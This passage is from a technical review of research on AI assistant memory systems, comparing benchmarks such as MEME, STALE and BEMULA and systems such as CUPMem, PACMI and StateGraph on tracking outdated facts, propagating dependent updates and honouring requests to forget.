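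When GPT-4.1 mini read the entire conversation, it scored 3% on both tasks, about the same as the memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% on Cascade and 34% on Absence. Both models had every relevant fact in their context window but usually failed to apply the rules, so the problem is not specific to memory stores.

The low scores may be partly due to the standard prompt, which tells the model to answer with only the value and not to explain. This rules out the written reasoning that helped models so much in the two-hop experiments. Prompting for the steps helped some of the memory systems, but the largest improvement came from having Opus 4.7 manage MD-flat's file, which raised MD-flat's scores to 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence in a subset of 20 episodes.

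The researchers also removed the user's warnings from 20 episodes. The user still said that one fact depended on another, but no longer added that the first would change if the second did. Even when the models were given only the relevant facts, GPT-4.1 mini's score on Absence fell from 37% to 4%, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 64% to 20%. Cascade scores hardly changed. The models seem to have recognized uncertainty largely because the user had told them to expect it. People rarely give such warnings in ordinary conversation, so the 37% and 64% probably overstate how well the models would do there.

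### Are MEME's expected answers right?

MEME's answers follow from stated rules, so they are less open to dispute than STALE's. However, the researchers found ten Absence questions where the expected answer, "uncertain", was wrong because the conversation did give a new value. They excluded these questions from the revised results.

Some of the rules are also odd. The user with tendinitis had said they would stop drinking alcohol if their health condition changed, so when the tendinitis clears up, the expected answer is that they no longer drink. A sensible assistant might wonder whether the user meant a different kind of change.

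Plans raise a similar difficulty. Someone who said they would take the subway after moving might have changed their mind, so "you were planning to take the subway" would be a reasonable answer. The LLM judge has instructions to reject hedged answers and answers in the future tense. This strictness could have lowered the systems' scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain scores near zero. In the Cascade episode that the researchers traced through all six systems, every system gave the old value without hedging.

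To check the judge, one of the researchers marked 144 answers by hand and agreed with it on 142. The Cascade and Absence scores also stayed close to zero in repeated runs of four of the systems on ten episodes.

### STALE: the assistant has to infer the connection

Chao and colleagues set two conditions for the implicit conflicts in STALE. The first is that the user's new message contradicts an earlier belief once general knowledge is taken into account:

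mₙ ⊨_K ¬vₒ(a)

Here mₙ is the new message, K is general knowledge, and vₒ(a) is the old value of some attribute a, such as how the user gets to work. The sign ⊨ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The second condition is that no message states the contradiction openly. The message "I no longer cycle" would break this condition, but "I broke my leg" would not.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, split evenly between two types of conflict. Type I conflicts concern a single attribute, like the utilities in Portland. In Type II conflicts, a change to one attribute affects another, as when the broken leg affects cycling to work.

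Language models wrote both messages, starting from a list of 104 everyday attributes. The researchers then placed each message in a short conversation and mixed the two conversations with unrelated ones, for a total of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has one question of each of the three kinds described earlier, which makes 1,200 in all. For the cyclist with the broken leg, they might be:

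- **Direct question (State Resolution):** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise (Premise Resistance):** Since the user enjoys their daily bike commute, can you recommend a new scenic route?
- **Practical request (Implicit Policy Adaptation):** What is the best way for me to get to the office tomorrow?

The first five rows of the table show models that read the conversations directly. The last five show memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini.

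| System | Direct, Type I | Direct, Type II | Premise, Type I | Premise, Type II | Request, Type I | Request, Type II | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0% | 25.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
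| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Zep | 10.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| A-Mem | 13.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but it objected to only 30% of the false premises about the same changes. The gap was larger for Qwen3.5-27B, at 76% and 4%. In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle mentioned settling into a new place in Austin. When asked where the user lived, LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighborhood resources as if the user still lived in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle.

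Almost every system did worse on conflicts across attributes (Type II) than on Type I conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 64% over the three questions for Type I and 46% for Type II.

Only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. That comparison slightly favors the plain model, because the memory systems had to process the full history. The history didn't fit in the plain model's context window, so the researchers shortened it by removing only unrelated sessions. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that checks old records whenever new information arrives, scored 68.0% with the same model.

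A few systems did better on practical requests than on direct questions, which is odd if answering a request requires knowing that the old fact has changed. Chao and colleagues suggest that the two abilities are partly independent. Alternatively, some answers may fit the new situation by luck. An assistant with no memory might suggest a taxi to the office, which would suit a user with a broken leg. The judge is instructed to fail vague answers, but a specific lucky guess could still pass. A run without memory would show how often this happens. *HEAMS* (2026), a later comparison of memory systems, included one when it reran STALE.

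### Does a scorpion in a boot mean that the user has moved?

In one of the paper's main examples of a Type II conflict, a user says they have got used to the pace of life in Portland. Later they mention finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland. But they could be on a trip, or staying with family for the summer.

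The scenarios that the paper describes vary a lot in how strongly the new message supports the expected conclusion:

| Earlier message | Later message | Expected conclusion | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees friends two evenings a week | Works night shifts and is usually free one evening a week | Can't keep both evenings | Very little |
| Cycles to work every day | Broke a leg | Can't cycle for now | Little, until the leg heals |
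| Lives in Seattle | Has settled into a new place in Austin | Has moved to Austin | Some: they might keep both homes |
| Seals the windows against coastal damp | Sweeps red grit off stucco and waters agave | Lives somewhere dry | Some: they might be looking after another house |
| Is used to life in Portland | Found a scorpion in a boot | No longer lives in Portland | A lot: they might be traveling |

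One difference is the direction of the inference. A broken leg causes someone to stop cycling, so the assistant reasons from a cause to its effect. Finding a scorpion would be an effect of having left Portland, so the assistant has to reason from an effect back to one of several possible causes. Chao and colleagues place both examples in Type II, so the Type II scores don't show how well a system handles each kind of inference.

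The way the researchers built STALE's scenarios probably made weak evidence more common. For Type II, their prompt tells the model to act as a mystery novelist who hides clues in casual conversation. They also filtered the unrelated sessions to remove anything that might support or contradict the new message. The filter's example is a user who has recently moved and later mentions enjoying the West Coast weather. STALE gives the assistant only one clue, whereas in real life somebody who moved to the desert would probably mention it more than once, and each mention would make it less likely that they were only on a trip.

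At least one member of the research team reviewed each scenario. Reviewers discussed ambiguous cases and rejected conflicts that rested on a loose association or on a new message too weak to overturn the old one. But the paper doesn't report how often independent reviewers agreed that a conflict was real, so the number of debatable scenarios is unknown.

The scoring reduces the problem for direct questions. An answer passes if it recognizes that the old information may no longer be valid, so the assistant doesn't have to declare that the user has left Portland. It could say that the user lived there but now seems to be somewhere hot and dry. The scoring is stricter for practical requests, because the answer has to fit the new situation and the judge fails vague responses. Asking the user where they are may be the best response in the scorpion example, but it could lose the point.

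*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* handles such cases more carefully by scoring outright withdrawal separately from cases where a memory should become uncertain, count for less, or be overridden only in a particular situation. The scorpion would then be a reason to doubt the Portland address but not to discard it.

### When the leg has healed

A new message can also become outdated, since a user with a broken leg may be cycling again three months later. Chao and colleagues therefore gave each scenario a date for its questions. They had a language model estimate the latest date on which the new message would still affect the practical request, then checked whether the direct question and the request still had their intended answers on the chosen date.

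This removes the obvious errors, such as a question about a six-week cast asked a year later. But the second check has instructions to prefer the latest date that still works when a date needs correcting. Some questions could therefore fall near the end of a recovery, when the user could plausibly be cycling again. The prompt also has no separate line for the current date, so the model has to judge from the conversation history how much time has passed.

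The false premises are harder to defend as a test, because a question that assumes the old fact is itself evidence that the fact may be true again. If somebody asks for a new cycling route because the user enjoys their daily ride, the user's leg may have healed. An assistant that always trusts the latest statement would recommend a route. Still, an answer could pass by acknowledging the injury, for example by suggesting a route for when the leg is better. Yet apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, no system in the table objected to more than 4% of the false premises.

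### What did the human check cover?

Chao and colleagues had people mark 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using the same rules as the LLM judge. The judge's marks matched theirs on 95.8% of the answers, and it passed only 2 of the 133 answers that people had marked as failing.

It was too strict on practical requests, where it failed 7 of the 42 answers that people had passed. If it made this error at the same rate on all practical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true scores on them would be about 85% for Type I and 66% for Type II, instead of 71% and 55%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 42 answers.

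The check shows that the judge applies the rules much as a person would, but not that the expected conclusions are correct, because the rules assume they are. A person marking an answer about the scorpion would, like the judge, have assumed that the user had left Portland.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 31% of the direct questions in Type II, and debatable conclusions could explain much of that. They can't explain weaker results such as GPT-5.4's 65% failure rate on the direct questions in Type I, where the conflicts are usually clearer, and answers only had to allow for the possibility of a change.

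A different limitation could make scores too high. Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, at least according to its answer key, so a system could pass all the direct questions by replying that any old information may be out of date, which would be over-invalidation. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* addresses this by including questions whose answers stay the same after the change, which a system gets wrong only if it treats too much as outdated. MEME also has questions about facts outside the chain of dependencies, so a system that discarded everything would lose points on those.

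### Results on newer models

Stronger models do better on MEME when they see all the evidence. In October, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the full conversations, and it scored 48% on Cascade and 24% on Absence. With only the relevant evidence, it scored 82% and 92%. But when the same model worked through existing memory systems, none of them got above 10% on Cascade. (The scores count only the answers after the change, so they are not directly comparable with MEME's own.)

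In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored under 2% on Cascade even when it had all the relevant evidence and nothing else. All the memory systems in STALE used GPT-4o-mini, so their low scores may reflect the model's weakness as much as any flaw in how they store and retrieve facts. CUPMem's 68% shows that the model can do much better when the software breaks the task into explicit decisions, but a fair test of the other systems would still need a stronger model.

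A newer paper, *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapts STALE's Type II conflict scenarios to a team of AI agents, where one agent leaves and returns after the others have changed the shared information. It compares its own method for checking old memories on an agent's return, also called TRACE, with five simpler methods.

| Model | Best simpler method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
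| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Gemini 3 Flash with the best simpler method beat the other two models with TRACE. It also scored far above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on Type II in the original benchmark, but the new setting may account for much of that gap. In the adapted version, every method starts from a record of the team's current state, including what changed while the agent was away, whereas an ordinary assistant has to find the one relevant remark among 50 sessions of conversation.

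## Where is the update lost, and what recovers it?

To find where systems lose an update, *MEME* follows one episode about a software project through all six of its memory systems. The answer to the test question is initially Hyunwoo Nam, but a stated rule changes it to James Lee if another fact about the project changes. The user then reports that change. All six systems stored the old answer, the rule and the change, but still answered "Hyunwoo Nam".

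| System | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| BM25 | The keyword search returned five passages, and the change was not among them |
| Graphiti | The search returned the rule and the old answer but ranked the change too low |
| MD-flat | The model read its file but did not copy out the line about the change |
| Karpathy Wiki | The model answered from an article with the rule and the old answer, and did not use the daily log that recorded the change |
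| text-embedding-3-small | The search returned the change, but the model gave the old answer |
| Mem0 | The search returned the change, but the model gave the old answer |

So four systems failed at retrieval and two at answering. One episode can't show how common each failure is, but the researchers also counted failures for the two plain search systems over 40 episodes, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the answers. They counted Cascade questions that a system answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. When the search returned five passages, the change was missing from them in 32 of the 57 failures. In the other 25, the search returned both the rule and the change, but the model still answered incorrectly. The rule was never missing, probably because it names the fact that the question asks about, while the message about the change names a different fact.

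### Storage and upkeep

Storage worked in that episode, but the rules and changes in MEME's conversations are explicit. GPT-5.4's short notes sometimes left out facts that users mentioned only in passing, as in the question about where Rachel had moved.

Most designs are weak at revising older records when a new fact arrives. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) explains that Mem0 overwrites or deletes a record that conflicts with a new one, which destroys the evidence for the old value. Zep, which runs on Graphiti, keeps the old record and marks it as no longer valid, but only one record at a time. If a project deadline moves, Zep invalidates the old deadline without rechecking the meetings and team assignments planned around it.

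Chao and colleagues measured how often upkeep failed in LightMem, the best existing memory system on STALE. When new information arrives, LightMem retrieves the most similar records, and a language model decides whether any need updating. The outdated record was among the top three in 60.5% of cases. But the model judged only 3.3% of those outdated records to need an update, so LightMem caught about 2% of all outdated records. The main obstacle was the decision about whether to update, since the search usually found the right record. This is perhaps not surprising for implicit conflicts, since a note about utilities in Austin doesn't contradict a note about living in Seattle unless the model infers why someone would set up utilities there.

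### Retrieval and answering

LightMem left nearly all the outdated records in place, so the model had to tell old information from new when it answered. The table shows what the search returned in its top 20 records for each of STALE's three kinds of question.

| | Direct question | False premise | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old evidence ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
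| New evidence ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answer despite new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

Direct questions and false premises mention the old fact, which probably explains why the old record came first so often. Practical requests don't mention it, and the old record came first for only a quarter of them. The model still got most of the practical requests wrong, so the ranking can't explain all the errors.

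Estimating roughly from these figures, accuracy on direct questions would have risen only from 37% to about 44% if LightMem had always retrieved the new evidence and the model had used it equally well. Accuracy on false premises would have stayed near 1%.

Individual cases show how much a question's wording matters. When someone asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, the old Seattle record ranked first and the highest-ranked Austin record came tenth. In another case, a user who saw friends two evenings a week had started night shifts that left one evening free. The model failed a question asking it to schedule two meetups, even though the new evidence ranked second and its answer mentioned the night shifts. When asked whether the user could commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday evening, it correctly advised against them, even though the new evidence ranked fourth.

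Chao and colleagues also examined two models that read the full conversations, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. They measured how much each model attended to the old and new sessions, compared with neighboring, unrelated sessions. While processing the question, the models clearly attended more to both relevant sessions than to their neighbors. But while processing the new session, they attended barely more to the old session than to an unrelated one. A model that reads about the broken leg may therefore not connect it with cycling until someone asks about the commute.

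On practical requests, correct answers tended to coincide with relatively more attention to the new session, especially in the middle layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample had at most 20 scenarios per group and attention doesn't fully determine a model's answer.

### Changing one part at a time

*MEME* changed one part of the systems at a time to find out what would recover the lost updates. The starting scores in the table differ because the experiments used different episodes and answering models.

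| Change | System | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts for storing and retrieving | MD-flat | 7% → 2% | 3% → 0% |
| 20 retrieved passages instead of 5 | BM25 | 2% → 2% | 8% → 22% |
| 20 retrieved passages instead of 5 | text-embedding-3-small | 2% → 0% | 10% → 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 writes the answers | Average of six systems | 3% → 2% | 2% → 6% |
| Prompt that spells out the reasoning steps | text-embedding-3-small | 3% → 34% | 0% → 42% |
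| Prompt that spells out the reasoning steps | Mem0 | 0% → 12% | 0% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 maintains the store | MD-flat | 0% → 32% | 8% → 60% |

An automatic optimizer produced the better prompts by adding advice to the existing instructions. MD-flat's new prompt included advice to record chains of dependencies and to "infer uncertainty when dependencies conflict". MD-flat became much better at other tasks (its Tracking score rose from 30% to 92%), but not at Cascade or Absence. The optimizer ran for only two steps on ten training episodes, so a better prompt may well exist. It kept the default prompt for Mem0, so that run didn't test a better prompt.

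The experiment with deeper retrieval is hard to interpret. With 20 passages, the system had known the old answer and then failed to update it in only 22 of the 128 Cascade cases. In nearly all the others, it had already failed the question before the change, even though both systems store the full conversations. At 40 passages, the retrieved passages still lacked the change in 12 failures. That is odd, because 40 passages should cover all of the about 20 to 23 sessions in an episode.

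Removing the unrelated chat made little difference either. In three systems, Cascade and Absence scores stayed between 0% and 14% whether the episodes contained 0, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens of it. Without the paired control, the Absence score of text-embedding-3-small would have appeared to rise from 16% to 63% as the amount of unrelated chat grew, because the chat distracted the model and it answered "I don't know", which happens to match the expected answer.

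The step-by-step prompt has the model identify any dependency rules, check whether the fact they rest on has changed, and then give the current value. It helped most in the two systems where the change had reached the model in the traced episode. MD-flat and Karpathy Wiki, which had failed at retrieval, did not improve, and BM25 and Graphiti gained at most 16 points. This supports the diagnosis from the trace, but the prompt would be a poor fix for everyday use because it gives the model the method for exactly this kind of question and lowered BM25's score for repeating facts word for word from 100% to 55%.

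### Why did Opus succeed with a text file?

MD-flat leaves the contents of its text file up to the model that maintains it, and Opus 4.7 recorded each rule on its own line. For the user with tendinitis, it listed the rules about yoga and Crysthene Pool separately. When the tendinitis cleared up, Opus applied both rules and wrote the results into the file. A later search could then find the new exercise routine stated directly, and the answering model only had to repeat it.

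When no rule gave a new value, Opus removed the dependent facts. In one software project, the team moved its deployment from Narvex Cloud to Thandrel Infra. Opus deleted five facts that depended on the old service, such as the deploy command, and added a note to ask the user for new ones. The answering model later said, correctly, that it didn't have the information.

Other models did not do this consistently, as the results for MD-flat on 20 episodes show:

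| Model maintaining the file | Exact Recall | Tracking | Cascade | Absence | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95% | 70% | 0% | 8% | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 28% | $0.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 25% | 13% | 12% | $0.11 |
| Opus 4.7 | 60% | 20% | 32% | 60% | $1.52 |

GPT-5's Absence score is misleading. In one episode, the user moved house, and GPT-5 replaced all 32 entries in a file with four new ones. This deleted the record of the user's commute, so GPT-5 later said it had no information about the commute and got credit for recognizing uncertainty. The paired control couldn't catch this, because GPT-5 had known the commute before the move. This was over-invalidation, since GPT-5 also deleted the 31 other entries.

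Opus lost less information, but it still paraphrased facts and dropped old values, so Exact Recall and Tracking both fell. An assistant that worked this way might correctly discard the 35-minute commute but be unable to list the user's past addresses. Opus also cost about 23 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini. Some of the remaining errors probably came from the answering model, Sonnet 4, which made many mistakes even when it received only the relevant facts.

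The exact scores for Opus are uncertain. In three repeat runs with a newer answering model, they averaged 38% on Cascade and 43% on Absence. MD-flat with Opus still came first on both.

The same model, Opus, barely helped the other two systems. With it, Mem0 scored 3% on Cascade and 0% on Absence, while Graphiti scored 0% and 4%. Mem0 breaks conversations into separate short facts, and Graphiti turns them into links between pairs of entities. Both formats lose the "if this changes, then that" wording, so the system has no rule to apply when the change arrives. A capable model is therefore not enough if the storage format can't hold what the model has worked out.

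### Revise when storing, or reason when answering?

Opus revised the dependent facts as soon as the change arrived. The step-by-step prompt did not change the memory store, and the model instead worked out the consequences when someone asked. The two approaches scored about the same on Cascade, with 32% for MD-flat with Opus and 34% for text-embedding-3-small with the prompt. The second approach used GPT-4.1 mini and was far cheaper, but it relied on a prompt written for this kind of question.

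Revising early means a later search needs to find only one record. But the system has to do the work even if nobody ever asks about the commute, and a mistaken revision stays in the store. Reasoning later keeps the original records intact, but it works only if the search returns both the change and whatever connects it to the question.

The outdated conclusion can also mislead the model even when the corrected fact is available. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* tested this with a simulated supply-chain assistant that drew conclusions from invented facts, some of which were later corrected. Accuracy was 90.7% when the old conclusion stayed in memory next to the corrected fact, and 99.6% when it was removed. Replacing the old conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so nearly all the harm came from what the conclusion said rather than from the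 extra text.

### CUPMem

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to do most of the revision at storage. It sorts records into ten areas of life, such as health or transport, and each area has a few more specific slots, such as "current commute mode". Suppose that the user who cycles to work reports a broken leg:

1. CUPMem extracts the new fact and files it under health.
2. A language model predicts which other areas the injury could affect, such as transport, and CUPMem collects the older records there. It also searches the rest of the store for a limited number of other candidates, in case the prediction missed something.
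3. A language model decides whether each older record still holds, is outdated, needs a new value, or has become uncertain. CUPMem marks the cycling record as outdated but keeps its text.
4. When a question arrives, CUPMem checks what the question assumes. If it assumes that the user still cycles, CUPMem blocks that assumption and answers from the records that are still active.

CUPMem scored 68.0% overall on STALE, but its scores varied widely by kind of question. Averaged over the two types of conflict, it scored 90% on direct questions and 76.5% on false premises, but only 37.5% on practical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the full conversations, scored 63% on those requests. CUPMem's developers also designed the benchmark, so they knew it would test false premises, and they gave the system a step for handling them. They fixed the list of slots before the evaluation and didn't use the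 test scenarios to write it. But the list limits CUPMem to kinds of information that somebody thought of in advance, which is why they describe the system as a prototype.

A test by Xiong and colleagues provides some outside evidence that the design works. They ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on 20 Type II episodes from their adaptation of STALE, and it scored about 82%, with one unanswered episode counted as wrong. It used many more tokens than their own method. In the original study, CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario and LightMem about $0.02. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, since A-Mem cost $0.38 and scored 5.1%.

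### PACMI and the sold-out hotel

PACMI, the system by Wang and colleagues, replaces CUPMem's prediction of affected areas with explicit links between records. Its four states are, in order, "active", "needs verification", "historical only" and "superseded".

In the paper's example, a user is planning a hotel stay. Suppose the assistant has one record that Hotel X has rooms on January 10 and another that the hotel's restaurant serves vegetarian food. The first record supports a claim that Hotel X is a good choice for the trip, and the assistant used that claim when it decided to recommend the hotel. The assistant then learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10.

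A language model first compares the new evidence with the existing records and classifies it as an update to the record about available rooms, and that record becomes "superseded". PACMI then follows the links from that record. A "supports" link changes the next record to "needs verification", so the claim that the hotel is a good choice becomes doubtful. A "used by" link changes the next record to "historical only", so the recommendation no longer counts as current advice. The restaurant record also concerns Hotel X, but it stays "active" because no link leads to it. If several paths lead to the same record, it takes the state furthest from "active".

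The states then affect retrieval. PACMI scores each record by its similarity to the question and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for its state. New evidence gets an extra 0.06. If every record had a similarity of 0.60, and ignoring small bonuses for recency and matching topics, the scores would be:

| Record | State | Question about now | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel X is sold out | Active, new | 0.78 | 0.70 |
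| The restaurant serves vegetarian food | Active | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Hotel X is a good choice | Needs verification | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Recommendation to book Hotel X | Historical only | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Hotel X has rooms | Superseded | 0.38 | 0.72 |

PACMI puts the new evidence first if the user asks where to stay, and the old records first if they ask why the assistant once recommended Hotel X. The doubtful claim can still reach the model in either case, but PACMI labels it with its state. Finally, a separate step checks whether the question assumes something outdated and, if so, adds a correction to the prompt.

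### How much does following the links help?

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each, about the current situation, a false premise and the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers. The best alternative, an imitation of A-Mem, made 29, all of them on false premises. (An imitation of CUPMem made 60, but it left out the search for affected records, so this says little about CUPMem itself.)

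Most of PACMI's advantage came from its check for false premises. Without that check, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When PACMI was stopped from following links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). This effect may have been small because each case had only six old records and the model usually saw five records at a time, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences without help from the states. The effect could be much larger with thousands of records, but nobody has tested PACMI at that scale.

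Keeping the old text was important. A simpler method that rewrote records in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. In one case, it changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist and could no longer give the previous one.

The test cases also make PACMI look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers supplied the links between records, and every record a link led to needed to change, so PACMI could not make the mistake of following a link and withdrawing a record that was still true. Links to records that remain true are common in real use. For example, the user who moves to Portland may have needed a car both to commute and to visit their mother, and would still need it for the visits.

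### Finding the links

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* describes StateGraph, a later system with the same first author, which tries to find the links in the conversation itself. StateGraph first collects pairs of records that might be connected, for example because they concern the same task or because the user said "so" or "because". A language model then judges, for each pair, whether the second record would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same.

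Suppose a user is free on Friday afternoon, and the assistant has concluded that a review at 3 p.m. is possible. That conclusion would fail if the user were not free, so StateGraph records a strict dependency. If the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, StateGraph withdraws the conclusion unless other evidence still supports it. If the dependency were weaker, StateGraph would only mark the conclusion as uncertain.

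StateGraph identified affected records better than a reimplementation of CUPMem did, and its lead grew with distance from the change. Its F1 score was 6.9 points higher for records one step away and 26.0 points higher for records three or more steps away. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds for CUPMem and 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for a plain search. The test had only 50 cases, all written by StateGraph's developers, so these margins could change considerably on other data.

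A system may not need to find every link between a fact and the conclusions that depend on it. In the supply-chain experiment from *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. A language model recorded which facts materially supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, following these links reached only half of the dependent conclusions, but at least 95% of those that had become wrong. Random links, equal in number and accuracy, reached about two thirds of the wrong conclusions.

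Suppose, for example, that a user needs a car if they live outside town or visit clients, and that they live outside town but don't visit clients. Their need for a car then depends only on where they live, and starting to visit clients wouldn't change it. The system can safely leave out the link to client visits, as long as it rechecks both facts when the user moves into town. The experiment used yes-or-no rules like this one, which often include links that a system can ignore. In FactConsolidation's chains of lookups, every link matters, so there was almost nothing to leave out.

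## Does deleting a memory remove what was derived from it?

CUPMem and PACMI keep the text of outdated records. This works for a user who has moved, but not for one who asks the assistant to forget a medical diagnosis. In three benchmarks from October 2026, assistants could often still produce facts they were supposed to have lost.

An update, such as a new address, mainly requires searching forward from the changed fact to whatever depends on it. A deletion also requires this, because the system may have made summaries and other copies from the deleted record. It may also require searching backward, because other records can imply the deleted fact without stating it.

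### Hiding, down-weighting and erasing

Suppose a user mentions that they have diabetes. The memory store may soon hold the original message, a saved memory of the diagnosis, and a profile that describes the user as a diabetic who likes low-sugar recipes. It may also hold an appointment with a hormone specialist and a question about carrying needles on a plane. If the user then asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis, the system could respond in several ways:

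| What the system does | What happens to the diagnosis | How it could come back |
|---|---|---|
| Hides it | Every record stays, and the model has instructions not to mention it | The model fails to follow the instructions |
| Down-weights it | The records rank lower in searches | A question closely matches one of them |
| Erases the saved memory | One record is gone | The chat or the profile still contains it |
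| Erases the message and everything made from it | No stored text states it | The appointment and the needles together imply it |

Down-weighting is the most common approach in the research Ding and colleagues surveyed. It requires few resources and suits memories that have become less useful, but it doesn't satisfy a request to delete. Some interfaces let users delete a memory, but this removes only the record the user can see.

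To erase the derived copies as well, the system has to identify them. Ding and colleagues observe that summarizing often destroys the information needed to do this. Once a model has condensed many messages into a short profile, nothing may connect the remark about recipes to the message about diabetes. Some systems also keep a log that nobody can alter, so that auditors can later check what information the system had and when. Deleting an entry from the log to fulfill a user's request would violate that restriction.

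### BEMULA: asking the assistant to forget

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested what happens when a user simply tells the assistant to forget something. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 generated conversations with an average length of about 85,000 tokens. The simulated users make 135 requests of six types:

| Type | Requests | Example of what to forget | How well systems forgot |
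|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 | From 0% (Mem0) to 46% (A-Mem) among memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna |
| Several facts | 23 | A study plan and a favorite cycling trail | At most 52% among the same systems (A-Mem) |
| Whole category | 26 | All financial information | Above 30% only for LangMem and models reading the full history |
| Inferred fact | 13 | How long the user has lived in their home | Too few requests for a firm comparison |
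| Time period | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 | Above 30% only for LangMem and models reading the full history |
| Replacement | 21 | Old restaurant preferences, now replaced by Italian | At least 62% for every system using either of the two stronger models |

In a second version of each conversation, small talk replaces the requests. This version is the paired control, and a system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew the fact there. (Replacement requests are an exception, because there the system has to give the new value.)

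No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, which is 2 of 135, and most passed none. This is partly because the standard is very strict. To pass, a system has to answer every question about a request correctly, including several that try to draw out the deleted fact, as well as three questions about unrelated facts. That comes to about 15 questions per request. A system that got each of them right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 3.5% of requests. The separate scores are therefore more informative:

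| System | Model | Remembered without a request | Forgot on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Full history, no memory system | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| LangMem | GPT-5.6-Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| LangMem | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |
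| A-Mem | GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | GPT-5.6-Luna | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | GPT-5.6-Luna | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
| Plain search | GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |

Most of these systems failed because they have no way to act on a deletion request. Plain search stores the request like any other message, which usually adds another copy of the fact because the request restates it. SimpleMem turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem revises its records only offline, too late for the test. A-Mem can't delete a note but can rewrite it, which probably explains why it did better. Mem0 can delete records, but its model rarely did, and its wrong answers usually contained, word for word, the fact that should have been deleted.

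LangMem can remove notes during a conversation, but this feature is off by default, so Xie and colleagues switched it on. It removes only notes that a search returns, and it was less effective in longer conversations. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem forgot 66.7% of the targeted facts in the ten shortest conversations and 21.9% in the ten longest.

The last column probably overstates how much the systems leaked. A system gets credit for resisting an extraction attempt only if the same attempt succeeds in the version without the request, so a model that refuses to answer both times gets no credit, even though it reveals nothing. Still, simple rewording was usually enough to extract the fact from the systems that forgot least.

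### Over-deletion and inferred facts

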